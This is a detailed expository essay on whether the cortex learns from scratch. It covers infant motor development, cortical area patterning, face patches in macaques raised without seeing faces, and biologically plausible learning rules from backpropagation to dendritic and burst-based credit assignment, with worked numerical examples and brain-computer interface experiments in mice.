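If the cortex has to learn before it is useful, something else must control a newborn's behaviour. Blumberg and Adolph (2023), in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, argue that it is the brainstem. Electrical stimulation of the motor cortex produces movements in adults, but in rats it begins to do so only about 25 days after birth, three weeks after fibres from the motor cortex reach the spinal cord. Until then, neurons in the rat's motor cortex fire after a movement, so they seem to be sensing it, while neurons in part of the midbrain fire before it. In kittens younger than 60 days, stimulation produces movements at 5% of sites in the motor cortex, and this rises to the adult level of 67% by about three months.

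Researchers can't insert electrodes into healthy babies, so the human evidence is less direct. A stroke in the cortex often paralyses an adult at once, but a similar stroke around birth has no detectable effect on movement at first, and the disability typically appears after six months or more. Magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex is harder to interpret. In their first paper, Blumberg and Adolph write that it makes newborns move, but in a reply to critics, *Infant action and cognition* (2023), they write that it activates the arm muscles without producing movement.

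Their argument could undermine one kind of evidence for evolved modularity. Psychologists infer what babies know from where they look. In one experiment, newborns looked longer at four objects after hearing four syllables, and at twelve after hearing twelve. In another study, of three-month-olds, a part of the parietal cortex that adults use to judge number was active when the number of objects changed. The researchers suggested that this region is predisposed to process number, possibly from birth. Blumberg and Adolph reply that the cortex does not yet control where babies look, so the activity may come from the structures below the cortex that do.

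Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, object that even adults don't think with the cortex alone; judging number, for example, also involves structures below it. They add that babies under six months already have cortical networks laid out much like an adult's, including regions that respond to speech and faces. They suggest that the cortex influences behaviour weakly from the start and more strongly over the first year, though they admit that this goes beyond the data. Blumberg and Adolph answer that macaques follow the same late timetable as rats and cats, which makes cortical control of the limbs unlikely in humans before six months. But they found no stimulation studies of eye movements in any young animal, and most research on what babies know depends on eye movements.

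If the cortex learns from scratch, it should gain control of movement late, and Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph in support of this hypothesis. But a cortex full of inherited knowledge would also have no effect on movement until its output connections matured. Evidence that newborns can manage with little control from the cortex therefore doesn't show that their cortex contains nothing useful.

### How areas get their places

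The cortex's map of areas starts to form before the senses can shape it. In a mouse embryo, cells at the front of the developing cortex release the protein FGF8, which becomes more dilute towards the back. Two proteins that control other genes also form gradients. PAX6 is most abundant towards the front and sides, and EMX2 towards the back and midline. When researchers added FGF8 at the front, the area that represents the whiskers formed further back than usual. A second source of FGF8 at the back produced a partial second copy of that area. In embryos without EMX2, the future visual cortex is smaller and the frontal areas are larger.

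These gradients resemble the spatial genes in the model of Barabási and colleagues. They can signal a cell's position in the cortical sheet, but they don't determine in detail what the neurons in each area will respond to.

V1 neurons also start to become tuned to angles before an animal sees, and they are tuned even in animals whose eyelids have never opened. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment in which the two eyes never saw anything at the same time but still developed matching maps of preferred angles. Some researchers concluded that an inherited scaffold of connections lays down the map. But long deprivation weakens the tuning, so it needs activity to persist. Activity could also help create the tuning, since disrupting the retina's spontaneous waves disturbs the visual cortex. The tuning could therefore involve learning even though it begins before sight.

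Reading shows more clearly how inherited wiring can guide learning. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for natural selection to have built a reading module, yet readers develop an area selective for written words in nearly the same place on the underside of the left hemisphere. Researchers scanned children at age 5, before they could read, and again at age 8. At 5, the future reading area did not respond more to letters than to faces or invented characters. In 11 of the children, they also traced the area's long-range connections at 5. For each child, they used the other children's data to learn how connections relate to later responses to words, then predicted where that child's reading area would be. The predictions were off by 1.3 millimetres on average. A child's own connections at 5 also predicted the pattern of responses to words at 8 better than other children's responses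 at 8 did.

Five years of hearing speech could have shaped those connections, so Li, Osher and colleagues (2020), in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, looked at newborns scanned within a week of birth. Activity in language regions was already more closely linked to activity in the future reading area than to activity in neighbouring visual areas. Babies hear some speech in the womb, so this doesn't completely exclude learning, but they haven't seen any writing. The most plausible explanation is a connectivity prior, an inherited bias in which regions connect. It makes one patch of visual cortex the easiest place to learn to read, but doesn't specify any letters.

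### Monkeys that never saw a face

Faces are a harder case, because they have mattered to primates for millions of years. Macaques have several face patches, small areas in the temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to other objects. For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues wore welders' masks while raising three macaques by hand, and used curtains to keep them from seeing other monkeys. The animals had toys, moving furry surrogates and daily play. They saw no faces except in a few pictures during tests, which started at 90 days or later.

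Four normally raised monkeys developed the usual face patches. The three deprived ones had weak or inconsistent responses to faces, or none. They still had areas for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and the map of the visual field across their visual cortex was normal. In photographs, they looked longer at hands than at faces, while the normally raised monkeys looked longer at faces.

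Arcaro and colleagues conclude that monkeys inherit the map of the visual field but no face template. In normally raised monkeys, a preference for looking at faces develops before face patches do. They propose that infants learn to look at faces because faces are rewarding, and that repeatedly seeing faces at the centre of gaze makes the neurons representing that part of the visual field selective for them. Scenes fill peripheral vision, and scene areas form where the cortex represents the periphery. *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, which followed four normally raised infants, also found that face patches emerge over months after birth.

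The same results are also compatible with modules. The deprived monkeys may have been born with an immature face area that disappeared without use. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* adds that when the monkeys later saw faces, their responses never became as strong as normal, which suggests a critical period or a lasting difference in how they looked at things. Arcaro and colleagues reply that a predisposition that disappears without experience is weak and hard to distinguish from learning. Even if the cortex has to learn what a face is, the normal positions of the other areas show that it doesn't learn its whole layout from scratch.

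Other evidence on innate interest in faces conflicts. *Face processing in animal models* cites a study in which Japanese macaques preferred faces despite being raised without seeing any. Arcaro and colleagues re-examined that experiment and found that the deprived animals' preference was not statistically significant, while the normally raised animals' preference was. With so few monkeys, a real but weak preference would be easy to miss.

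*Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* presents a different problem for the gaze theory. People who had been blind since birth felt 3D-printed faces and other objects during a brain scan, and part of the usual face region responded selectively to the faces. They had probably touched faces before, so this is not evidence for inherited knowledge of faces. But they had never seen one, so gaze cannot have determined the region's location. Long-range connections seem to explain it better, as they do for reading.

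In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an artificial network to classify pictures that contained no faces. It could still tell faces apart about as well as a normally trained network, and some of its units responded selectively to faces, though less so than after normal training. General experience of objects can evidently produce much of what face recognition needs, without an inherited template. It is unclear why such experience didn't give the monkeys normal face patches.

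### What each finding suggests is inherited

| Finding | What it suggests is inherited | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Visual tuning in rewired ferrets' auditory cortex | Common circuit; long-range wiring that sets its input | The map was cruder than in V1 |
| Different neuron counts and branches across areas | Hyperparameters | Activity may cause some of the differences |
| Areas move or change size with FGF8 and EMX2 | Area map | Reveals little about processing within areas |
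| Tuning to angles before sight | Local wiring, possibly content | Retinal activity may have trained it |
| Early connections predict the reading area | Long-range wiring | Babies hear speech in the womb |
| Braille activates visual cortex | Long-range wiring | Experience may have strengthened it |
| Late cortical control of movement | A timetable of maturation | Says little about content |
| No face patches in monkeys that saw no faces | Area map, but no lasting face content | An innate patch may have withered |
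| Face region in people born blind | Long-range wiring, possibly content | They had probably touched faces |

Most of these findings suggest that the genome specifies the layout of the cortex rather than its content, and a rough layout would need little of the genome. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts the number of cortical areas at 10 to 15 in small-brained mammals and close to 200 in humans. A table giving one of 16 connection strengths for every ordered pair of 200 areas would need 200² × 4 = 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. Fifty 8-bit hyperparameters for each area would add 10 kilobytes. Real wiring also has to match up positions within each pair of areas, and growing fibres have to reach their targets, so the true amount is higher. But even a hundred times as much would be 3 megabytes, which is within the range of plausible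 estimates for the brain's share of the genome.

### When does a growing brain start to learn?

An artificial network has an obvious starting point, after the program sets the initial weights and before training begins. The critic who doubted Byrnes's argument about random wiring asked what the equivalent would be in a brain. It might be when the first synapses form, when surplus synapses disappear, at birth, or when all the senses begin to send signals. Some neurons are already active while others are still moving into place, so construction and learning happen together, and classifying a given change as one or the other could be arbitrary.

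Byrnes replied with a test that doesn't require identifying a moment when learning starts. Suppose someone eventually writes a program that does the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons. If that program looks like a learning algorithm that starts without useful content, the cortex learns from scratch in the sense that matters to Byrnes, no matter how messily it develops in the embryo.

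The critic agreed that such a program was conceivable, but expected its design to include a lot of inherited detail. Byrnes would accept that some of this detail could be in the learning rule and the architecture. The critic thought some might also be in the initial weights, and that animals have too much to learn in too little time to do without a head start. Byrnes's test clarifies the disagreement, but nobody can run it until such a program exists.

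## How could synapses know which way to change?

If the cortex has to learn most of what it does, the genome must supply a learning rule that works across many stages of processing. When a child misnames a letter, the badly adjusted synapses may be in visual areas, in speech areas or anywhere in between, as Whittington and Bogacz (2019) point out in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*. Credit assignment means working out which of these synapses should change, and in which direction, to improve performance. This is difficult because a synapse can respond only to the activity of the two neurons it joins, the local voltage and the chemicals that reach it. None of these directly shows whether the child would have done better with a stronger synapse.

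The oldest proposal is Hebbian learning, which strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together. This lets a network learn regularities in its input but doesn't steer it toward any goal. In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025) trained a multilayer network on handwritten digits using only a Hebbian rule. Neurons in the middle of the network came to respond most strongly to particular digits, but some responded to more than one, and the network classified poorly. Galloni and colleagues concluded that information about errors has to travel back from the output.

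### Backpropagation with one hidden layer

Backpropagation calculates how much a small change in each connection would reduce the error. Take a network with inputs xᵢ, a middle or "hidden" layer, and outputs yₖ. Hidden neuron j multiplies each input by a weight vⱼᵢ and adds up the results. Its activity hⱼ is some function f of that total:

aⱼ = Σᵢ vⱼᵢ xᵢ and hⱼ = f(aⱼ)

Each output is a weighted sum of the hidden activities, yₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ hⱼ. If the correct value is tₖ, the error is eₖ = tₖ − yₖ, and the loss is L = ½ Σₖ eₖ².

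Now suppose that vⱼᵢ increases by a tiny amount ε:

1. The total aⱼ rises by ε xᵢ.
2. The activity hⱼ rises by f′(aⱼ) times that, where f′(aⱼ) is the slope of f, or how strongly the neuron responds to a little more input.
3. Each output yₖ rises by wₖⱼ times the rise in hⱼ.
4. The loss falls by eₖ times the rise in yₖ, added up over all the outputs.

Multiplying these together, the loss falls by ε xᵢ f′(aⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼ eₖ. Apart from ε xᵢ, everything in this product is the same for all the synapses onto neuron j, so it can serve as that neuron's own error:

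δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼ eₖ

A hidden neuron's error is therefore its slope times the weighted sum of the errors downstream. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, so

Δvⱼᵢ = η δⱼ xᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The output weights change by η eₖ hⱼ. In a deeper network, the same formula gives the errors of each layer from the errors of the next one.

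### Three-factor rules

A simpler possibility is to send one signal to every synapse. The signal may come late, because neurons fire within milliseconds while actions such as reaching for an object take seconds. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) review a solution in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*. Joint activity leaves a temporary mark at the synapse, the eligibility trace. The synapse changes strength only if a third signal, such as dopamine after an unexpected reward, arrives before the trace fades. Leaving out some constants that *Meta-SpikePropamine* includes, the trace and the weight change are

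Eⱼᵢ(t + 1) = γ Eⱼᵢ(t) + xᵢ hⱼ

Δvⱼᵢ = η M Eⱼᵢ

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the trace that survives each time step. M is the broadcast signal, and it is the same for every synapse.

Some plasticity doesn't fit this form. In part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, experiments are inconsistent with rules that require the sending and receiving neurons to be active at once. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* therefore uses a trace that depends only on activity in the sending neuron.

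### The same synapse under both rules

A simple example is a network with one input, x = 1, two hidden neurons and one output. The weights from the input are v₁ = 0.5 and v₂ = 0.4, and the weights to the output are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. Both hidden neurons have a slope of 1, so their activities are 0.5 and 0.4. The output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.6. If the correct answer is 1, the error is 0.4. The learning rate is 0.1.

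For the synapse onto hidden neuron 2, backpropagation gives δ₂ = 1 × (−1) × 0.4 = −0.4, and the weight changes by 0.1 × (−0.4) × 1 = −0.04. The weight should decrease because neuron 2 suppresses an output that is already too low.

Under the three-factor rule, joint activity leaves a trace of 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. If half of this trace has faded when the broadcast signal arrives, and the signal is the error, 0.4, the weight increases by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.008 when it should decrease. The synapse onto neuron 1 also gets stronger, as it should. Both neurons were active and both receive the same signal, so the rule cannot change their synapses in opposite directions.

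A better three-factor rule makes use of random fluctuations. The trace records how far the neuron's activity departed from its usual level, and the broadcast signal reports how much better than usual the result was. If neuron 2 fires a little more than usual and the result is worse, its synapse weakens. Suppose both hidden neurons fluctuate by 0.1 up or down. Multiplying neuron 2's fluctuation by the improvement in the loss, then dividing by 0.1², gives an estimate of δ₂:

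| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Improvement | Estimate of δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.7 | +0.035 | +0.35 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | +0.075 | −0.75 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.3 | −0.165 | −1.65 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.045 | +0.45 |

The average is −0.4, exactly the value from backpropagation. But two of the four estimates have the wrong sign, because neuron 1's fluctuations also affected the result, and neuron 2's synapse receives no information that separates their effect from that of neuron 2's own fluctuations.

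More neurons make this worse. If each neuron k fluctuates by a small amount ξₖ, equal to plus or minus σ, the estimate for neuron j is approximately

δⱼ + Σ δₖ ξₖ ξⱼ / σ²

where the sum covers all the other neurons. Each of them adds noise as large as its own δ, with a random sign. With N equally important neurons, the typical noise is √(N − 1) times the signal. With 10,000 neurons, it is 100 times the signal, and it takes about 10,000 trials of averaging just to bring the noise down to the size of the signal.

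In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) compared the two approaches on a simple task. A rule that delivered the same reward to every neuron learned slowly, while backpropagation quickly brought the error close to zero.

Backpropagation also multiplies three factors: the activity before the synapse, the slope of the receiving neuron's response to its input, and a teaching signal, Σₖ wₖⱼ eₖ. Unlike the other rule, it gives each neuron its own teaching signal. Most theories of learning in the cortex propose how such a signal could reach each neuron.

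### Why the brain can't simply run backpropagation

The formula for δ₂ contains −1, the strength of the synapse from hidden neuron 2 to the output. That synapse carries signals only towards the output, so the error has to come back by another route with the same strength. The weight transport problem is that a whole network needs a backward copy of all its forward weights, and the copy has to change whenever they do. Cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always, and no known mechanism copies one synapse's strength to another. Neurons transport substances back along their output fibres, but Lillicrap and colleagues note that this is orders of magnitude too slow.

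Timing is another difficulty. An artificial network computes its output first, then sends errors back while keeping the earlier activities in memory. Cortical neurons, however, receive signals from areas above and below them all the time. An error that has travelled back through several areas may arrive after the eyes have moved, when the neurons' activity no longer matches it.

Errors can also be negative, as neuron 2's is, but a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times a second. There is a similar problem with weights, because gradient descent can turn a positive weight negative, whereas a biological neuron's output is generally either excitatory or inhibitory from early development onwards.

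### Random feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward weights don't have to match the forward ones at the start. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. Suppose one hidden neuron happens to receive a positive signal whenever the output is too low. Its incoming synapses change to make it more active in those cases. The ordinary rule for output weights then strengthens its connection to the output, because it is active when the output needs to rise. After that, extra activity in this neuron raises the output. The random feedback has become useful because the forward weights have adapted to the backward ones.

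Feedback alignment misclassified 2.1% of handwritten digits, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. After the researchers randomly removed half the connections in each direction, feedback alignment still misclassified only 2.4%. However, *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026), which reviews this work, reports that random feedback alone performs poorly in deeper networks and on harder tasks.

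The obvious remedy is to let the backward synapses change too. If the forward and backward synapses between two neurons undergo the same changes while both slowly decay, the difference in their starting strengths fades until they are equal. But this requires some mechanism to keep the changes the same. Newer methods use noise instead. A random fluctuation in one neuron slightly affects the neurons it drives, and the backward synapses can use this effect to estimate the forward strength.

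These theories need feedback that reaches every layer, though the initial strengths of the feedback connections can be arbitrary. Some cortical feedback is more selective than the theories require. *Laminar-specific cortico-cortical loops in mouse visual cortex* reports that in the two deepest layers of the visual cortex, fibres from another area connect more strongly to neurons that project back to that area than to those that project elsewhere.

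### Errors as changes over time

A network can also avoid separate error signals by comparing its activity at two moments. First it predicts an outcome. Then the real outcome arrives, and two-way connections spread its effect back through the network. If a hidden neuron then becomes more active, its activity during the prediction was too low, and its active inputs should strengthen. The rise or fall in activity gives the sign of the error, so no neuron has to fire at a negative rate.

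O'Reilly (2026) proposes a detailed answer in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*. Many ordinary connections from the cortex produce a prediction in the thalamus, the structure that relays most signals to the cortex. Every 100 to 200 milliseconds, bursts from a few unusually strong connections from lower cortical areas replace the prediction with what actually happened. The thalamus sends both patterns back to the cortex in turn. At each synapse, an enzyme that favours strengthening competes with one that favours weakening. If the strengthening enzyme reacts faster, a rise in activity from prediction to outcome strengthens the synapse and a fall weakens it.

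O'Reilly cites an experiment in which stimulating pairs of neurons in brain slices produced this pattern, while steady activity had no lasting effect, even at a high rate. The experiment is good evidence that synapses can respond to changes in activity, but it doesn't show that these changes carry errors from distant areas in a living brain.

Theories of this kind usually need a signal showing when the real outcome is present. Whittington and Bogacz point out that this matters less for predicting sensations, because the next sight or sound always arrives. The connections in the two directions would still have to roughly match for the synaptic changes to approximate backpropagation.

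O'Reilly argues that only his theory combines a proven algorithm with plausible circuits and chemistry. Part of his case is that nothing has rivalled backpropagation for training artificial networks. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey by Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), also concludes that the largest networks depend on backpropagation or closely related methods. But it adds that mainstream chips suit backpropagation better than sparse local updates, so its success in machines is only moderate evidence about brains.

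### Predictive coding and prospective configuration

In predictive coding, each layer has value neurons, which represent the layer's current values, and error neurons, which represent the difference between those values and what the neighbouring layer predicts. Value neurons change their activity until the errors acting on them balance. If the output is free to vary, all errors fall to zero and no synapse changes. But if the output is held at the correct value, some errors remain, and each synapse changes in proportion to the activity of the neuron before it multiplied by the error at the neuron after it.

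In the small network above, fixing the output at its correct value of 1 makes the hidden activities settle at 0.633 and 0.333 instead of 0.5 and 0.4. Their errors are +0.133 and −0.067, exactly a sixth of the values from backpropagation. The synapses from the input therefore change in the same proportions as under backpropagation.

Backpropagation changes the output synapses in proportion to the original activities, 0.5 and 0.4, while predictive coding uses the settled activities, 0.633 and 0.333. With the old output weights, the settled activities would produce an output of 0.933, already close to correct. Some researchers use the term prospective configuration for this process, in which activity first moves towards the pattern that the network should produce after learning, and synapses then change to make that pattern permanent. Proponents argue that this disturbs earlier learning less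 than backpropagation does.

Standard predictive coding requires very specific wiring. Each error neuron needs its own value neuron, and Whittington and Bogacz find no evidence of such one-to-one wiring in the cortex. Feedback weights must also match forward ones. Signals pass through an error neuron at every stage, so they must cross nine synapses in a row to make a prediction in a five-layer network, compared with four in an ordinary network.

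Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) try to relax these demands in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*. They put predictions and errors in two separate streams of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, and the streams influence each other within each area. Prediction and error neurons need only be loosely paired, and a surplus of prediction neurons even improved performance. The model's neurons also respond to where their voltage is heading, which compensates for delays and removes the need for separate phases.

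### Errors held in dendrites

Another way to avoid paired neurons is to keep the prediction and the error in different parts of one neuron. Pyramidal cells receive most of their input on branches called dendrites. Basal dendrites, near the cell body, mostly receive signals from the senses or lower areas. The apical dendrite reaches towards the surface of the cortex and mostly receives feedback, as Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026) describe in *Local processors*.

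*Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* used this separation but still needed two phases. *Dendritic error backpropagation in deep cortical microcircuits* (2018) replaced the phases with inhibitory interneurons, which act on nearby cells. These interneurons learn to predict the feedback from the area above and cancel it in the apical dendrite. When a teaching signal changes activity in the higher area, the feedback no longer matches the prediction, and the difference is the error. The error is positive if there is excess excitation and negative if there is excess inhibition.

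Galloni and colleagues built a similar model with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells. When they fixed the synapses onto the dendrite-targeting interneurons at random strengths, the network classified poorly. In their earlier network, which they trained with backpropagation, fixing the connections of interneurons that target the cell body had not hurt performance. So a theory of this kind may require the genome to specify different learning rules for different types of interneuron.

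Precise cancellation is hard to maintain over many areas. Max and colleagues trained their own model, which has separate error neurons, and two dendritic models to imitate artificial networks of increasing depth. The dendritic models did worse once errors had to cross more than two areas, while the model with error neurons performed about as well as backpropagation. This is a serious problem for the dendritic models, but the comparison leaves out some of the hardest biology. To save computing time, they gave the feedback connections a noisy copy of the forward weights instead of having those connections learn the weights, and they let error neurons have negative activity.

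Errors also have to reach the right branch of a dendrite. *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment* (Safaai, Richards and Sabatini, 2026) derives the exact synaptic update for a branching neuron. The update multiplies quantities available at the synapse (incoming activity, voltage and electrical resistance) by an error for that part of the branch. This local error is the cell body's error multiplied by how strongly voltage in that part of the branch affects the cell body.

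With restricted feedback, which shrank to a single number for most branches, the networks scored 5 to 6 percentage points below backpropagation on three image tasks. A three-factor rule came close to backpropagation when each neuron received its own error as a single number and shared it among all its branches. The main difficulty in these experiments was therefore getting the right signal to each neuron. Brain recordings in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* suggest that such neuron-specific signals exist.

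Some neurons don't have clearly separate dendritic compartments. Zenke Lab's *Breaking Balance* (2025) proposes that in these neurons, feedback briefly shifts the balance between excitation and inhibition, and that the direction of this shift signals the error.

### Bursts and the June 2026 theory

A neuron that combines a prediction and an error has to send both through a single output fibre. In burst-based theories, the number of firing events carries the neuron's ordinary activity, and the fraction of those events that are bursts carries the error. A single spike and a rapid burst each count as one event.

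Suppose that 20% of a neuron's events are normally bursts, so 50 events should include 10 bursts. If feedback to the apical dendrite raises this to 15, the excess of 5 strengthens recently active inputs. If the neuron produces only 6 bursts, the shortfall of 4 weakens them, which lets the neuron signal a negative error even though its firing rate cannot be negative.

The receiving neurons then have to separate the two messages. Synapses that tire quickly respond about equally to a burst and a single spike, so they pass on ordinary activity and would have to carry signals up the hierarchy. Synapses that strengthen during rapid firing respond mostly to bursts, so they pass on errors and would have to carry signals down to apical dendrites. *Distinct organization of two cortico-cortical feedback pathways* supports one part of this scheme with its finding that feedback from the whisker area of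 the motor cortex to that of the sensory cortex made certain deep neurons burst more when it coincided with direct stimulation.

The original burst model needed a separate phase to measure each neuron's normal burst rate. Greedy and Zhu's later model, in *Single-phase deep learning in cortico-cortical networks*, removes that phase and gives roles to four types of interneuron, one of which inhibits other interneurons. According to von Hünerbein and colleagues, versions with individual spikes have solved only small tasks, such as simple logic problems. The versions that classify images replace spikes with average rates and send the two messages separately, so they don't test whether real synapses could keep the messages separate.

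In June 2026, Greedy, Zhu and colleagues extended this approach in *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment*. In their theory, separate feedback pathways to different cell types control the balance of excitation and inhibition in dendrites. That balance determines when neurons burst, and therefore which synapses change. Their networks learned complex image recognition and tasks with rewards without stopping for a separate learning phase.

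The theory also predicts that interneurons limit the number of independent signals in the error feedback, or its dimensionality. If 1,000 neurons receive different mixtures of ten independent signals, the feedback has ten dimensions. This is between broadcasting a single signal to all neurons and sending each neuron its own error. *Efficiently Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback* (2025) also explores this intermediate range. Greedy and colleagues suggest that this limit could explain why the density of interneurons varies across the cortex. If they are right, interneuron density is a hyperparameter of learning that the genome could easily adjust.

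### What each theory requires the genome to specify

| Theory | Molecular rules | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast three-factor rule | A fading trace and a response to dopamine or a similar signal | Widely branching fibres that release the signal |
| Feedback alignment | A response to a teaching signal, perhaps a rule for aligning feedback | Feedback to every layer, at any initial strength |
| Changes over time | Two competing enzymes with different speeds | Two-way connections and two kinds of input to the thalamus |
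| Predictive coding | Change in proportion to activity and error | Value and error neurons, with matching feedback |
| Dendritic errors | Change according to dendritic voltage, with separate rules for interneurons | Interneurons that can predict feedback from the area above |
| Bursts | Change according to bursts | Different synapses for upward and downward signals, and several interneuron types |

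A broadcast rule might need only a few molecular mechanisms and some widely branching fibres, but large networks learn slowly with it. The faster rules also need an inherited feedback circuit.

Such a circuit could take up little of the genome if its instructions refer to cell types instead of individual cells. With 50 types, three places on the receiving neuron and 4 bits for each connection strength, a table like the earlier one for cortical areas would take 50² × 3 × 4 = 30,000 bits, or less than 4 kilobytes. Guiding the fibres would again require more instructions, but the same set could be reused across the whole cortex.

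Theories that depend on exact partners require much more genetic information. Naming one partner for each of the cortex's 10¹⁰ neurons would take about 33 bits per neuron, or more than 50 times the capacity of the genome in total. Development would have to pair neurons by a simple local rule, such as connecting to a near neighbour, or the circuit would have to work with loose pairing, as the model of Max and colleagues does. The genome is even less able to specify matching feedback weights in advance, because they involve trillions of individual synapses whose strengths keep changing as the animal learns. It would instead have to supply either a second learning rule that keeps the feedback aligned or a main rule that works without matching weights.

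## What do recordings from learning neurons show?

A brain could learn by broadcasting one signal to all its neurons or by giving each neuron its own error, so only experiments can show which it does. When an animal learns a natural skill, though, nobody knows whether any particular neuron should become more or less active. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues avoided this problem with a brain-computer interface, a device that turns the activity of chosen neurons into an effect outside the brain. They decided what effect each of these neurons would have, so they knew which ones should become more active and which less. The result was published in *Nature* in February 2026. Harnett's department, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, describes it as evidence that the cortex sends individual neurons their own teaching signals.

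### Neurons with opposite jobs

The team's January 2025 preprint, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, describes an experiment on six mice. In each mouse, the researchers picked eight or ten pyramidal neurons in layer 5, one of the deeper layers of the cortex, and randomly divided them into two equal groups. Activity in the "plus" group rotated stripes on a screen towards horizontal, and activity in the "minus" group rotated them away. A mouse that got the stripes to horizontal within 28 seconds received a drop of sugar water. At first, the mice's ordinary neural activity succeeded about half the time.

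The mice succeeded in 63% of trials during the first eight days and 80% during the next six. The plus neurons stayed about as active as before, while the minus neurons became quieter. The two groups were intermingled and equally active at the start, so a general change in alertness can't explain the difference.

The researchers used a fluorescent indicator to record each neuron at two points, one near the cell body and one far up the apical dendrite. The two points almost always lit up together, so they measured whether the dendrite's flash was larger or smaller than expected from the cell body's flash. Experiments on brain slices had shown that extra input to the far part of the dendrite makes its flash larger relative to the cell body's.

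If every dendrite received the same broadcast, the flashes of both groups should be relatively large at the same moments. Instead, the two groups showed opposite patterns:

| | Stripes turning towards the target | Stripes turning away |
|---|---|---|
| Plus neurons | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| Minus neurons | −0.14 | 0.05 |

The numbers are average departures from the expected flash, in standard deviations. The groups differ by only about 0.15 standard deviations in either column. The statistical tests are based on 240 to 292 neurons per group, but six mice with at most five neurons of each kind have at most 30. The team apparently counted the same neurons again on different days, which makes the result look more certain than it is. More convincingly, the pattern appeared in all six mice, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 64 if each mouse were equally likely to show it or its reverse.

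The dendritic signals also contained some information about success. A simple classifier using signals from the two seconds before a trial ended could tell successful trials from failures 57% of the time, compared with 49% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

To test whether the mice needed these signals to learn, the team used light to switch on interneurons that inhibit apical dendrites in a second group (four mice, judging by the number of sessions). The opposite patterns disappeared and the mice barely learned. They succeeded in 56% of the later trials instead of 80%, and earned 1.9 rewards a minute instead of 3.8. However, switching on these interneurons also cut activity near the cell bodies by almost 80%. The researchers recalibrated the task with the light on so that it was no harder at the start, but silencing that much activity could itself prevent learning. The evidence that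 the signals cause learning is therefore weaker than the evidence that they exist.

It is also unclear what the signals are. They followed changes in the error rather than its size, unlike the error signals in standard backpropagation. They would also fit target propagation, in which feedback specifies the activity a neuron should have had. They could come from higher areas of the cortex, from dopamine or from the local circuit, and might adjust the neuron's current activity without changing its synapses.

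### Which connections change?

Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, looked for changes in the connections themselves. Their interface moved a water spout towards the mouse when a single neuron in the upper layers of the motor cortex was active enough. They ran 78 sessions with ten mice, choosing a new neuron for each session. Within 40 trials, the chosen neuron's average response had more than doubled and the success rate had risen by 23 percentage points. Most of the surrounding neurons changed little.

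After each session, the researchers used light to activate groups of ten neurons and recorded which other neurons responded. They repeated this the next day, after the mice had learned to use a different neuron. If two sets of neurons had become more correlated during the task, activating one tended to have a stronger effect on the other. In the researchers' simulations, this happened when connections within the motor cortex changed, but not when only its inputs did. The correlation between these two changes was 0.06, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation, though measurement noise would hide much of any real relationship.

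Daie and colleagues found the strongest changes in connections from neurons that were active before the trial began, which seem to prepare the circuit for what follows. They had expected the strongest changes in connections from neurons active just before the reward. The brain may identify the early neurons as having a large influence on the outcome, which would require fairly sophisticated credit assignment. Or these neurons may belong to cell types whose synapses change more easily, perhaps because they respond more to dopamine or similar chemicals. A genome could specify the second mechanism simply by giving some cell types more receptors.

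### Different rules within one neuron

Most theories of learning in the cortex assume that a neuron's apical and basal dendrites have different roles. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama found that the synapses on these dendrites also follow different rules. They trained mice for two weeks to press a lever when a tone played (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*). They recorded from pyramidal cells in the upper layers of the motor cortex, using one sensor to detect when individual synapses received glutamate, the brain's main excitatory chemical, and another to follow activity in the receiving neuron.

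Synapses on basal dendrites strengthened if they tended to be active when the neuron fired, much as in Hebbian learning. Synapses on apical dendrites strengthened if they tended to be active at the same time as nearby synapses, so they grew stronger in groups. When the researchers stopped some neurons from firing, strengthening decreased on the basal dendrites but did not change on the apical ones, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025).

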